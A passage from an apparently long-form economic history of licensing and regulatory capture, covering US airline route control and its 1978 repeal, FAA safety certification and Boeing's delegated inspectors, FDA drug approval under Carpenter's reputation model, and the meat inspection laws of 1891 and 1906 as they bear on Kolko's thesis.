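The protected airlines did not make large profits, even if fares were nearly twice as high as they needed to be. John Robson, the board's chairman from 1975 to 1977, cited an article in American's in-flight magazine which said that the industry had only once in 25 years earned the 12 per cent return the board allowed.

Suppose the council in the taxi town fixes the fare at $12 and issues no new licences, but lets each of the ten licence-holders run as many taxis as they like. Passengers still take 1,000 trips a week and pay $12,000 for them. A taxi costs $800 a week to run, so adding one is worthwhile if it brings in more than that. The licence-holders keep adding taxis to win passengers from one another until there are 15, each making about 67 trips a week instead of 100. The $4,000 of weekly rent is now spent on running the five extra taxis. Passengers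 get a shorter wait, which most of them would not have chosen at that price, and the licence-holders earn nothing above their costs.

The board fixed fares but could not limit the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often. Levine said in 1976 that airlines could cover their costs with 30 to 40 per cent of the seats full. The official figures for empty seats understated the waste, because airlines fitted fewer seats than an aircraft could hold. A DC-10 designed for about 350 passengers typically had 250 seats, and when half of those were full it carried 125 people.

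Airlines also competed on meals, films and speed. They bought the DC-7, which cost 10 to 20 per cent more to operate than its predecessor, because it could cross the country nonstop. Robson argued that when jets made airlines far more productive around 1960, most of the gain went into excess flights, and ordinary fares hardly fell.

Licensing and price control had not been enough to make the airline cartel profitable, so its members also needed to limit output. In 1971 American, United and TWA used the Act's antitrust provisions to get the board's approval for an agreement to cut flights on several transcontinental routes.

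Employees received part of the money too. A 1934 labour ruling guaranteed pilots a share of the gains from better aircraft, and the 1938 Act required regulated airlines to comply with it. By 1977, wages and salaries took 45 cents of every dollar of revenue, according to Colodny. It is less clear that regulation raised pay rates. Muse said that Southwest started its first officers at $800 a month and Allegheny at $750, and that Southwest's captains earned $57,000 a year. Southwest's advantage was higher output per employee and per gate. In one month at San Antonio, it handled 26,000 passengers through a single gate, while Braniff used four gates for 27,000.

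The airlines claimed that the high fares also paid for flights to small towns. Kennedy's staff went through several airlines' books and found no significant such subsidy. As an example, Casey said that American carried passengers from San Diego to Los Angeles for about $12, less than the full cost, because many of them continued to Chicago or New York. But an airline would do that without a regulator, since the short flight brings it customers for the long one. Levine did find a few real cases, such as United's continued service to Elko and Ely in Nevada, whose senator, Howard Cannon, chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee.

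### Who fought deregulation

The industry's unions and most major airlines opposed the bills that became the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Casey said that airlines needed stability to finance new aircraft. Colodny worried that the largest companies would crush the rest, and Casey said that American would "whip Allegheny". Even a protected airline with modest profits can lose a lot from competition if its aircraft, contracts and managers suit the protected market. Levine thought that some managements preferred "limping along" to a market they would not survive.

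Airlines were divided over the bills. Southwest and other low-fare airlines had reason to want access to interstate routes. United, the largest domestic airline, also came out in favour. By the late 1970s it wanted to end the exclusive certificates that one of its executives had been among the first to request in 1933. The board had seldom given United new routes, so the airline could hope to gain more than its rivals from the freedom to choose its own.

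Presidents Ford and Carter supported reform, as did Robson. Alfred Kahn, an economist whom Carter appointed to chair the board in 1977, began allowing more competition before Congress acted. The Act ended the board's control over entry and fares by 1983 and scheduled the board for abolition by 1985. It left safety rules in place and replaced hidden support for small towns with a direct subsidy.

Levine had once tried to fit the history of the 1938 Act into Stigler's theory. In 1981, after Congress had repealed the rules over the objections of a well-organised industry, he proposed a simpler explanation. During the Depression, lawmakers distrusted markets, knew little about airlines and saw companies going out of business. The industry told them that competition would ruin air travel, and they believed it. On this view, Congress made a mistake in 1938 while trying to serve the public, and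 corrected it once economists and the flights in California and Texas had made its cost clear.

This fits McCarran's speech and the advice of the 1935 commission. But the repeal is weak evidence about the original motive, because the Congress of 1978 had different members and forty years of results to look at. Levine's account also gives the airlines a large part, though he says it does not matter whether they believed their own warnings. The episode matters a good deal to anyone judging a later request for licensing, because legislators acting in good faith can be persuaded by an industry's forecast of disaster and then take four decades to find out that it was wrong.

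Without the 1938 Act, the Post Office would have gone on awarding mail contracts, and airlines with mail income would have had a large advantage over those without it. The market would probably not have been free, but anybody could have started a passenger service. Mail also became less important as passenger traffic grew, so by the 1950s the market would probably have been much more open than it was under the board.

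### Fares and concentration since 1978

Inflation-adjusted fares have fallen a long way since 1978, but they were already falling before then because aircraft were improving. In the 1990s the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston made a better comparison, between actual fares and those the board would have set, and estimated that deregulation had lowered fares by about a fifth. This is a large saving, but smaller than reformers had expected from the gaps of around half in California and Texas. As Colodny had predicted, passengers on quiet routes did worse than those on busy ones. Fares fell most on long, busy routes, and some short, quiet ones became more expensive.

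He was also partly right about concentration. Dozens of new airlines started after 1978, but most failed, and the survivors merged. Allegheny, by then called US Airways, merged with American in 2013. Since then four companies, American, Delta, United and Southwest, have carried at least two-thirds of domestic traffic, or closer to four-fifths including the regional airlines that fly under their names. An airline that dominates an airport can often charge more there, and at a few crowded airports newcomers cannot get landing slots.

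The board's defenders can fairly argue that removing the entry licence did not keep the industry competitive. But the number of trunk airlines had also fallen under the board, from 16 to ten, while the law prevented anyone from replacing those that disappeared. National market shares are also a poor measure of how many airlines a passenger can choose from on a given route. Southwest, now one of the four, was asking the board for permission to fly from Chicago in 1977.

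## Certifying safety: aircraft, pilots and medicines

Congress took away the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes in 1978 but kept safety licensing. A new airline no longer had to show that the public needed it, though its aircraft, pilots and mechanics still had to pass the tests of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency responsible for air safety. Aviation firms had sought both kinds of regulation, safety rules in the early 1920s and control of routes in the 1930s.

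### Telling the two kinds apart

Entry licences and safety certificates both give a business permission it needs to operate, and the authority that grants them can usually take them away. To decide on an entry licence, the authority has to study the suppliers already in the market, but its decision on a safety certificate shouldn't depend on how many there are.

In hard cases, the test is whether the authority can refuse a fully qualified applicant because others already serve the market. If it can, the permission is an entry licence, whatever the law calls it. For example, the 1938 Act called its entry licences "certificates", and a pilot's "licence" is a safety certificate.

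Nuclear power, Senator Graham's example at the 2023 hearing, involves both kinds of licensing. Federal law tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to issue non-exclusive licenses for commercial reactors, and the commission mainly judges whether the applicant can build and run the plant safely. Many states also require a utility to show that the public needs a new power station. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, while holding that radiation safety was a federal matter. A state could therefore refuse a plant that met every federal safety requirement.

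Hospitals face a similar pair of rules. A state licenses a hospital after checking things like its building and staff. Most states also require a "certificate of need" for some new facilities or equipment, and existing hospitals can usually object. The original argument for the certificate was that insurers and the government reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so they would end up paying for unnecessary beds. The certificate is an entry licence, because a state can turn down an excellent hospital if another one across town has empty beds.

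The test classifies rules by their form, which is a poor guide to their effects. A safety test that costs $50 million may leave as few suppliers in the market as an entry licence would, and a safety test that companies grade themselves may not protect anyone.

### An industry that wanted inspectors

In the early 1920s Americans needed no federal licence to build or fly an aeroplane. Many pilots toured the country selling rides in army surplus aircraft that were irregularly maintained and often crashed. Even the official airmail service was extremely dangerous, and only eight of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired were alive eight years later, according to *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a history of aviation policy between the wars.

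In 1921 more than fifty executives from airlines and manufacturers, along with pilots, petitioned the president for federal leadership. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Broadcasters soon made similar requests to him.

The executives had commercial reasons. They hoped that certificates would eliminate unsafe designs and persuade the public that flying was more than a dangerous stunt. They also feared having to follow different rules in every state. Manufacturers may have hoped that inspectors would ground some of the surplus aircraft that competed with their new ones. The industry also wanted the government to build a national network of air routes. This was a request for public spending, which Stigler put first among the things an industry can get from the state.

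For five years the industry got no law. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an aviation lobby that often disagreed on what to do and a Congress worried about states' rights. This changed after a 1925 law handed the airmail to private companies, which made the lack of safety rules harder to ignore. President Coolidge also needed an answer to General Billy Mitchell, whose allies wanted a single department for military and civil aviation. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and recommended a small bureau in the Department of Commerce.

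William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and aviation enthusiast, wrote much of the House bill and then became the first official to administer the law. According to an FAA history, Coolidge signed it "at the urging of aviation industry leaders". But the industry had been urging such a law since 1921, and it passed once Coolidge had his own reasons to want it.

The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness and to examine pilots. He could demand a new design's calculations and details of its materials. These provisions did not let him consider whether the country had enough aircraft or pilots, and the Act forbade him to grant any "exclusive right" to use an airway. An applicant he turned down had 20 days to ask for a public hearing. The Secretary then had 20 days to hold it and another ten to decide, and the refusal was invalid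 if he missed either deadline. Under the 1938 Act, by contrast, the Civil Aeronautics Board could leave an application like World Airways' unheard for years and then dismiss it.

The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* summarises the first regulations, which MacCracken issued on 31 December 1926. Any aircraft used in interstate commerce needed a licence and an identification number, and so did its pilot and the mechanics who repaired it. Commercial pilots had to pass a medical, a written examination and a flight test, and to have flown a set number of hours alone. People already in the business who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on until July while the department considered their applications. The licensing rules did not apply to flights within a single state, but everyone on the federal airways had to follow the same traffic rules.

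The licence did not keep many people out. By December 1928 more than 17,000 Americans had applied to become pilots, over 80 per cent of them after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in May 1927. The rush owed more to Lindbergh's fame than to the regulations, but a department controlling entry would have had to decide how many of these applicants the country needed.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. MacCracken said in a 1929 speech that aircraft insurance premiums had fallen by 40 per cent since regulation began, even though the cover was broader. He was praising his own department, but insurers would have lost money by cutting premiums without good reason. However, Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reported that airlines had far more passenger deaths per passenger-mile in 1936 and 1937 than in 1933, although certification was in force throughout. In 1939, which the magazine called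 a banner year, nine passengers died in about 733 million passenger-miles, roughly 45 times the death rate on large American airlines in the mid-1990s.

Without the Act, more states would probably have written their own rules, and insurers and the Post Office would have set conditions too. An airline crossing five states would have had to satisfy all of them. The national licence may therefore have made it easier to start an interstate airline, even though it added a test.

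### Ending one permission and keeping the other

The airlines' defenders had argued since the 1930s that uncontrolled competition would make flying less safe, because struggling companies could not afford good aircraft. The 1978 reform tested this claim. The figures below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' official series, *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the rates in the last column are calculated from them.

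| Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Millions of aircraft-miles | Accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 90 | 17 | 1,130 | 8.0 |
| 1970 | 55 | 8 | 2,685 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 19 | 1 | 2,924 | 0.6 |
| 1990 | 24 | 6 | 4,948 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 56 | 3 | 7,524 | 0.7 |
| 2010 | 28 | 1 | 7,538 | 0.4 |

Single years can mislead, especially for deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counts one death in 1980 and 526 in 1985. The figures for 2000 and 2010 may also look slightly worse because in 1997 the FAA moved many small commuter aircraft into the same safety category as the large airlines. Still, flying clearly became much safer before 1980 and has continued to improve since, though more slowly.

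Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, examined whether competition had stopped the progress. Two earlier studies, one of accidents per departure and the other of deaths per passenger-mile, had found no break in the long-run trend after 1978. Savage repeated both with data up to 1996 and found none either. He then projected the trend of 1960 to 1978 forward. Deaths per passenger-mile followed the projection until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per departure levelled off and ended up well above their projected level.

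Savage attributed this to technology. Jets and better air traffic control had produced the large gains of the 1960s and 1970s, and no comparable invention followed. Blaming the reform would require showing that it held technology back, and he found little reason to think it had. For instance, cheap fuel would have kept the older jets in service under any system.

Savage did find some harms to safety. Between 1991 and 1995, new jet airlines had about 50 per cent more accidents and lesser incidents per departure than established ones, though their pilots were less likely to break air traffic rules. An earlier study covering 1982 to 1985 had found no such difference in safety. Airlines in financial trouble seem to have had slightly more accidents, at least if they were small or medium-sized. Some passengers also had to switch from jets to riskier commuter aircraft. He estimated the total at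 9 to 12 extra deaths a year.

He weighed this against the road deaths avoided. Lower fares and more frequent flights led people to fly instead of drive, and driving killed 12.8 people per billion passenger-miles in the late 1980s, compared with 0.27 for large airlines in the 1990s. Savage and a colleague had estimated that the reform prevented between 200 and 300 road deaths a year. The estimate depends on how many travellers would otherwise have driven, but it would have to be about twenty times too high for the reform to have increased deaths overall.

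Open entry also made more work for the inspectors. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA kept cutting staff until 1984. Over this period, the number of inspectors per airline fell from four to 1.5. The agency admitted that it had left routine inspections "mostly" undone while it certified new airlines. Savage found no sign of this in the accident figures but could not say how close the country had come to disaster.

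The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* recorded no deaths on board major scheduled American airlines in 2024. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Washington, killing 67 people. It was the country's first major airline disaster since 2009.

The comparison is strong evidence that air safety did not need limits on the number of airlines. It is much weaker evidence about how many lives certification has saved, because Congress never removed certification. Insurers, better engines and fear of crashes would have made flying safer anyway, and nobody can say by how much.

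### Boeing's inspectors

The American accident figures also leave out the worst recent failure of American certification, because it killed people on foreign airlines.

The 1926 Act already allowed the Secretary of Commerce to accept reports from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers". This was practical because the people who best understood a new aircraft had usually designed it. Over the decades the FAA came to rely heavily on the practice. From 2009 Boeing ran an internal unit whose members could approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose them and paid their salaries. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and about 45 FAA employees oversaw it.

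Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input, based on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 a false reading on a Lion Air flight made the software force the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

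Several investigations found that the FAA had not understood what it was approving. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not received a complete account of it. In 2020 a US House committee reported that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of employees in this role had said they perceived potential "undue pressure". After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the MAX might crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair.

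The case has some marks of corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened. Manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. But lobbying does not explain everything that went wrong, because the FAA was also deceived, which can happen to an agency that has not been captured. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and as a result the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Delegation made the deception easier because so few FAA engineers knew the design well enough to notice what was missing.

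In 2019 the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over which company employees could act on its behalf, forbade managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose systems critical to safety. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and pilots had to train on it in a simulator. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because nobody at the factory had put back the bolts that held it. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month in response.

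By the autumn of 2025 the FAA was relaxing its oversight of Boeing again. In September it let Boeing resume some final inspections, with the company and the agency doing them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month. Delegation has survived the scandal because ending it would be expensive. The FAA would need to hire far more engineers, and many of those who know enough to check a Boeing aircraft work for Boeing.

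### Drug approval and small companies

Certification can also fail by costing so much that small companies give up. The best evidence comes from American drug regulation. Since 1938 companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug works. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, which helped persuade Congress to give it more power.

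The FDA may not reject a drug merely because patients already have others, so approval is a form of safety certification, though a very demanding one. In a 1973 study, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 afterwards, and he blamed the amendments. He probably overstated their effect, since fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too, but later comparisons of the two countries still attributed a substantial part of the decline to regulation.

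*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) reviews studies of how the loss differed between large and small firms. Grabowski and Vernon argued in 1976 that the higher costs and risks were concentrating innovation in fewer, larger companies. Thomas found in 1990 that the 1962 amendments had reduced innovation more among small firms than among large ones.

Large firms also wait less for approval. Mary Olson studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 and found that the FDA was quicker with companies that had more employees, did more research and had submitted more applications. This held after she allowed for clinical factors and the priority the FDA had given each drug. Trials take a larger share of a small company's money, and its product also spends longer under review, when it earns nothing.

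Carpenter's model shows how a regulator could produce these results without favouring anyone, and established drug companies fought the 1962 law. Both points weigh against the inference a follower of Stigler would draw, that the large companies had captured the FDA.

### Protection without capture

Carpenter's regulator wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. If it approves a dangerous drug, a recall won't restore that reputation, because everyone will know it made a mistake. At every moment, it can either approve the drug or wait and learn more about the danger from trials, but if it waits, patients who need the drug will complain.

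Suppose approving a drug is worth 10 to the regulator, minus any harm the drug does, and waiting for one more trial reduces that value by 1. The regulator knows the first company well and is sure that the harm from its drug will be between 7 and 9, or 8 on average, so approving at once is worth 2 on average. Even a harm of 9 is less than 10, so a trial could not change the decision, and the regulator approves immediately.

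The second company is new. Its drug is equally likely to do harm of 2 or 14, which also averages 8, so approving at once is again worth 2. But if the regulator waits, it learns how harmful the drug is. Half the time it approves the drug and gains 8, and half the time it refuses and gains nothing. Waiting is worth 4 on average, or 3 after subtracting 1 for the delay, so the regulator waits.

Although the two drugs looked equally dangerous on average, the regulator made the new company wait because it had more to learn about that company, not because it was averse to risk.

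With the same numbers, suppose the familiar company has a poor reputation and the regulator is sure that its drug will do harm of about 9. Approval is still worth 1, and waiting would eliminate that gain. The regulator therefore approves this drug at once but still makes the new company wait, even though it expects the new company's drug to do less harm. In Carpenter's model, this can happen only if the familiar company's record is not too bad and the review is fairly short, because a long review gives the regulator time to learn about the new company.

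In the full model, results arrive continuously, and the regulator approves as soon as its estimate of the danger falls to a limit, η(t):

η(t) = δA − S(t)²F″ / 2σ²

A is the benefit of approving, and δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. S(t) is the regulator's remaining uncertainty about the danger after a review of length t, σ measures how erratic the trial results are, and F″ reflects how much the regulator could gain from a change in its estimate. The second term is the value of waiting. As evidence accumulates, S(t) shrinks towards zero and the limit rises towards δA, so the regulator will accept a higher estimate of danger.

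A company's history lowers S(t) before the review starts. In the model, the uncertainty about an unknown company is 1. If the regulator has approved nine of its products, that falls to 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth. The limit also starts higher for such a company, so its next product reaches it sooner. Large companies submit more products, so they become familiar faster.

Carpenter's second kind of protection favours whichever company reaches a market first, and it depends on pressure from patients. He assumes that people who already have a treatment stop demanding new ones. Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients and no treatment. A drug that cures 60 per cent of them would help 60,000 people, who have reason to press for its approval. Once it is on sale, 40,000 patients remain, so a second drug that cures 80 per cent would help only 32,000. Although the second drug is better, fewer people are demanding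 it, so A is smaller and the regulator takes longer to approve it.

This can fail if the first drug is poor. If it cured only 10 per cent of patients and the second cured 90 per cent, the regulator would approve the second faster. But if each new drug improves on the last by a smaller amount, at least some early entrants always keep an advantage.

So a safety regulator can behave a little like the Civil Aeronautics Board. It may take longer to approve a qualified applicant when others already serve the market, though it does not refuse one for that reason. Carpenter wonders whether a transport regulator would approve a first route from Chicago to Peoria sooner than a second one.

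Delay also hurts small companies more, even when the regulator treats every company alike. A start-up with one product may run out of money during a review that an established company could easily survive.

The model unrealistically assumes that companies submit products at a steady rate however strict the regulator is. In practice a strict regulator discourages weak applications, so the remaining ones might be expected to need less checking. Carpenter replies that this could not last, because a regulator that received only good products would relax, and companies would then start submitting bad ones again. Some uncertainty therefore always remains, so companies the regulator already knows keep their advantage.

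The model shows that a regulator can protect firms without being captured by them, which refutes Stigler's rule of inferring intentions from results. The FDA may still have been captured at times. Carpenter also considers companies with political influence and finds that influence increases the early entrant's advantage. An agency could therefore favour large firms both because it knows them and because they lobby it.

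The two explanations make different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink, and perhaps disappear, once researchers account for how many products each firm has submitted before. Early entrants should also gain most where patients are well organised, whereas the capture theory predicts that the companies' organisation should matter more. Studies by Carpenter and by Margaret Kyle in 2002 found that experienced firms entered drug markets faster, and that each market became slower to enter as it filled up. Both results fit the familiarity explanation, but capture could produce them too. A third possible explanation for Olson's findings is that experienced firms make better drugs. To rule that out, researchers would need to measure the true quality of each product.

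If Carpenter is right, insulating an agency from lobbyists will not put large and small firms on equal terms. Faster innovation would help newcomers more. When a regulator expects several better drugs soon, it has less reason to approve the first one quickly, so the first company's lead is smaller.

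## Rules that cost small rivals more: meat inspection and Kolko's thesis

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and Salop and Scheffman (1983) built the first formal model of it in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Hviid and Olczak explain its advantage over the older tactic of selling at a loss until a rival gives up in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Selling at a loss pays off only if the rival leaves, and few rivals believe a threat to keep losing money. A rival with higher costs has to charge more or sell less, so the company gains at once even if the rival survives.

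The early models dealt with variable costs, such as wages, which grow with output. Safety rules often impose a fixed cost instead. Suppose one large packer in a region slaughters 500,000 cattle a year, and forty small ones slaughter 5,000 each. Each packer makes a profit of $1 an animal. A new sanitary rule then requires concrete floors, drains and a separate room for making lard. Complying costs every plant $8,000 a year, whatever its size.

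| | Large packer | Small packer |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle a year | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Profit before the rule | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of the rule per animal | 1.6 cents | $1.60 |
| Profit after the rule, with the same sales | $492,000 | −$3,000 |

The small packers close. If the large one picks up half their trade at the old profit of $1 an animal, it ends up with $592,000, which is $92,000 more than before the rule.

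But if the small packers had been making $2 an animal, each would still have $2,000 left after paying $8,000 for the floors and drains, and would stay open. They would have no reason to sell less, because the $8,000 does not depend on how much they sell. The large packer would be $8,000 poorer and gain nothing. As in Macedoni and Weinberger's model, a fixed cost helps the large firm only if it forces some small firms to close or stops new ones from opening.

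### Bootleggers and Baptists

The large packer could hardly justify this rule to a legislature by citing its own profits, so it would do better with an ally who wanted the rule for a more respectable reason.

Yandle named such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, by Lee, explains the example behind the name. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed moonshine, wanted a ban on legal Sunday alcohol sales because it would remove their competition for a day. Legislators might not have passed a ban just to protect the bootleggers' profits, but Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, which was a reason they could give in public.

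Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes Yandle as saying that a carefully designed regulation can restrict competition while leaving citizens with "the impression that the only goal is to serve the public interest". The theory explains why such rules pass, but we can't judge from it whether they are bad.

Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1891, although the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair* says that Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* moved Congress in 1906 "for the first time to regulate food production". The usual account credits public-spirited reformers alone for meat inspection. Kolko, a socialist, used the 1891 law to argue nearly the reverse in *The Triumph of Conservatism*, his 1963 history of the Progressive Era. He held that the big packers were "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their many small competitors.

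### Pork exports and the law of 1891

The big packers of the 1880s were Chicago companies such as Armour, Swift and Morris, which their critics called the Beef Trust. They slaughtered animals on disassembly lines and shipped the meat in refrigerated railway cars, which was much cheaper than sending live cattle to butchers in the East. They also exported a lot of pork.

In the early 1880s Germany and several other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024). Newman, an economist and a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, is sympathetic to the packers and thinks the bans were partly protectionism, but he accepts that some of the pork was diseased.

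The packers at first opposed federal help. In February 1884 Chicago's packers and stockyards organised to "Kill the Bill" that would create the Bureau of Animal Industry, a federal agency to control livestock disease. Olmstead and Rhode (2019), in *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*, report that the bill's opponents dismissed the diseases as a myth. Western ranchers, who were buying expensive breeding cattle and did not want them infected, backed the bill, and a Wyoming association threatened to blacklist Chicago dealers who opposed it. The bill passed in weakened form. Kolko presents the new bureau as a response to the packers' export troubles and leaves out the packers' campaign against it.

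Exports kept falling, to $59 million in 1889, and the packers changed their minds. A bill of 1890 would have had inspectors examine meat at the port and required packers to keep pork in salt for sixty days. Armour's lobbyist got the inspections moved to Chicago and limited the rules for salted pork to countries that demanded them. Farrington (1908), the assistant chief of the bureau that enforced the resulting law, called it "a commercial rather than a sanitary measure" in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*.

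Germany was not satisfied, because nobody inspected the animals at slaughter. In March 1891 Congress required inspection before and after slaughter for exported meat and authorized it for meat crossing state lines. Philip Armour told the Chicago Tribune that his company had no objection. By the end of 1892 Germany, France, Italy and three other countries had lifted their bans, though European governments soon introduced new restrictions.

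The packers' rivals had also asked for inspection. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require live inspection of animals whose meat came from other states. Such a rule would have cost very little for a butcher who killed local cattle, but it threatened to shut out beef shipped already dressed from Chicago. Armour fought it in court. Here small firms were trying to raise large firms' costs, the opposite of what Kolko described.

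Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argues that the 1891 law and the Sherman Antitrust Act of the year before both partly reflected the fears of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and of farmers who had to sell their animals to the big packers. There is also evidence that the packers wanted help with exports, but in his account their request was only one of Congress's reasons for acting.

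The law also had a cost the packers had not expected. When inspectors condemned a diseased carcass, the packer lost the money, while a small firm without an inspector could sell meat from a similarly diseased animal. According to Newman, the big packers responded by secretly selling condemned meat domestically, and in 1895 Congress made it an offence to sell it across state lines. By 1904 inspectors were examining 73 per cent of the animals the four largest packers killed, but they rarely inspected small firms. In this respect the 1891 law had raised the big packers' costs, and extending it to every firm would remove their disadvantage.

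### The fight over the 1906 law

Sinclair wrote *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, to draw attention to the packinghouse workers. Its descriptions of the meat were fairly brief, but Wade, in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, says the uproar over them overshadowed the book's socialist message. Meat sales fell. Two magazines had already attacked the packers over working conditions and diseased meat in 1904 and 1905, but hardly anybody had noticed.

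The Department of Agriculture investigated and largely cleared its own inspectors, who were among the people Sinclair had accused. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted another opinion and sent Charles Neill, the Commissioner of Labor, and James Reynolds, a lawyer. They reported rotten wooden tables, bloody aprons, and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. The packers replied that the two men had never seen a slaughterhouse at work and had mistaken blood for dirt. Neill admitted to a House committee that the sights and smells had shocked him. Neither man had any experience of the industry, but they didn't need it to see that workers were spitting on the floors.

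Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana attached an inspection bill to the agriculture budget, and the Senate passed it on 25 May without opposition. The packers' allies ran the House Committee on Agriculture. One of them, William Lorimer of Chicago, promised that the committee would never approve the bill, "not if Little Willie can help it". Roosevelt had threatened to publish the Neill and Reynolds report if the House weakened the bill, and he sent the report to Congress on 4 June.

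At the committee's hearings that month, Thomas Wilson, a manager at Morris, spoke for the large packers. He welcomed more inspection and most of the report's sanitary recommendations. He complained that small competitors had "no losses for condemnation" and no expense for inspection, and he wanted Congress to bring them under the same rules. He objected only to particular clauses.

| Issue | Senate bill | Large packers | Law of 30 June 1906 |
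|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of meat sold abroad or across state lines | Required | In favour | Required |
| Federal sanitary rules for plants | Yes | In favour | Yes |
| Who pays for inspection | Packers | Wanted the government to pay | Government |
| Date on canned meat | Required | Opposed | Not required |
| Court review of inspectors' decisions | No provision | In favour | No provision |

Beveridge thought an industry that gained so much from inspection should pay for it. The packers answered that inspection benefited farmers and consumers too. They also objected to putting dates on cans, arguing that customers would refuse older cans that were still good, and offered to have such cans inspected again. The House would not yield on either point, and the Senate gave way.

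The packers lost the fight over court review. The House committee's version of the bill would have let them challenge inspectors' decisions in court, but the House dropped that clause after Roosevelt objected that it would cripple enforcement. Kolko describes the dispute over the bill as one about costs and dates, and does not discuss the clause. It deserves more attention, because companies that can delay a condemnation in court have much less to fear from a strict law.

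Inspection was fairly cheap, at roughly 4 cents an animal. Farrington puts the cost at $2,159,474 for the year to June 1907, and inspectors examined about 53 million animals in 1907. The big Chicago packers accounted for 60 per cent of inspected slaughter in 1908, so they would have paid about $1.3 million a year if the government had charged by the animal.

Public payment for inspectors, the clause the large packers fought hardest for, probably helped small plants as well. An inspector costs about the same at a plant that kills twenty animals a day as at one that kills several hundred, so charging plants for each inspector would have imposed the kind of fixed cost that closes small firms.

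### How good is Kolko's evidence?

Kolko quoted Sinclair, the packers' most famous enemy, who wrote that federal inspection "was, historically, established at the packers' request". Sinclair was referring to the earlier inspection system, which he thought was a sham to reassure foreign buyers, so the remark doesn't show that the packers asked for the law of 1906. He also had his own reasons for saying that the old inspectors worked for the companies.

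Much of Kolko's other evidence comes from the months when the packers were in serious trouble. In March 1906 J. Ogden Armour, who headed the family company, wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that trying to evade inspection would be "suicidal". In August the packers applauded when the Secretary of Agriculture promised them the strictest inspection on earth, and Swift and others advertised the new act as "a wise law". These statements were probably at least partly sincere, but a company whose customers had just read *The Jungle* would praise inspection whether or not it had wanted the law, especially once it could no longer stop it.

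Kolko's best evidence that the big packers wanted to burden small firms is from before the scandal. They had already pressed the bureau to stop dealers from sending condemned livestock to small packinghouses that had no inspectors. This would have hurt their competitors and kept sick animals out of the food supply, so people could have supported it either for profit or for public health. For the export motive, Kolko had a private letter from George Perkins to J. P. Morgan, in which Perkins expected the law to give the packers "practically" a government certificate for their goods worldwide. Perkins had no need to impress the public in a private letter, but he was writing about foreign sales and did not mention small competitors.

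Kolko also argued that the bill could not have passed almost unanimously if the packers had been powerful and opposed to it. Epstein's point about publicity fits the events of June 1906 at least as well, since public anger got the bill passed and the packers got their way on most of the details. Newman lists the historian James Harvey Young's 1989 book on the food laws among the public-interest accounts, which treat public pressure as central.

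Newman agrees with Kolko that the large packers gained from the law but thinks Kolko mistook their defence against regulation for a campaign to get it. In his account, reformers and politicians proposed a bill that would have hurt the packers, and the packers changed it until it suited them. He found no point at which they lobbied for a government-enforced cartel. The order of events supports him, since the packers' allies in the House began by trying to block or rewrite the Senate's bill.

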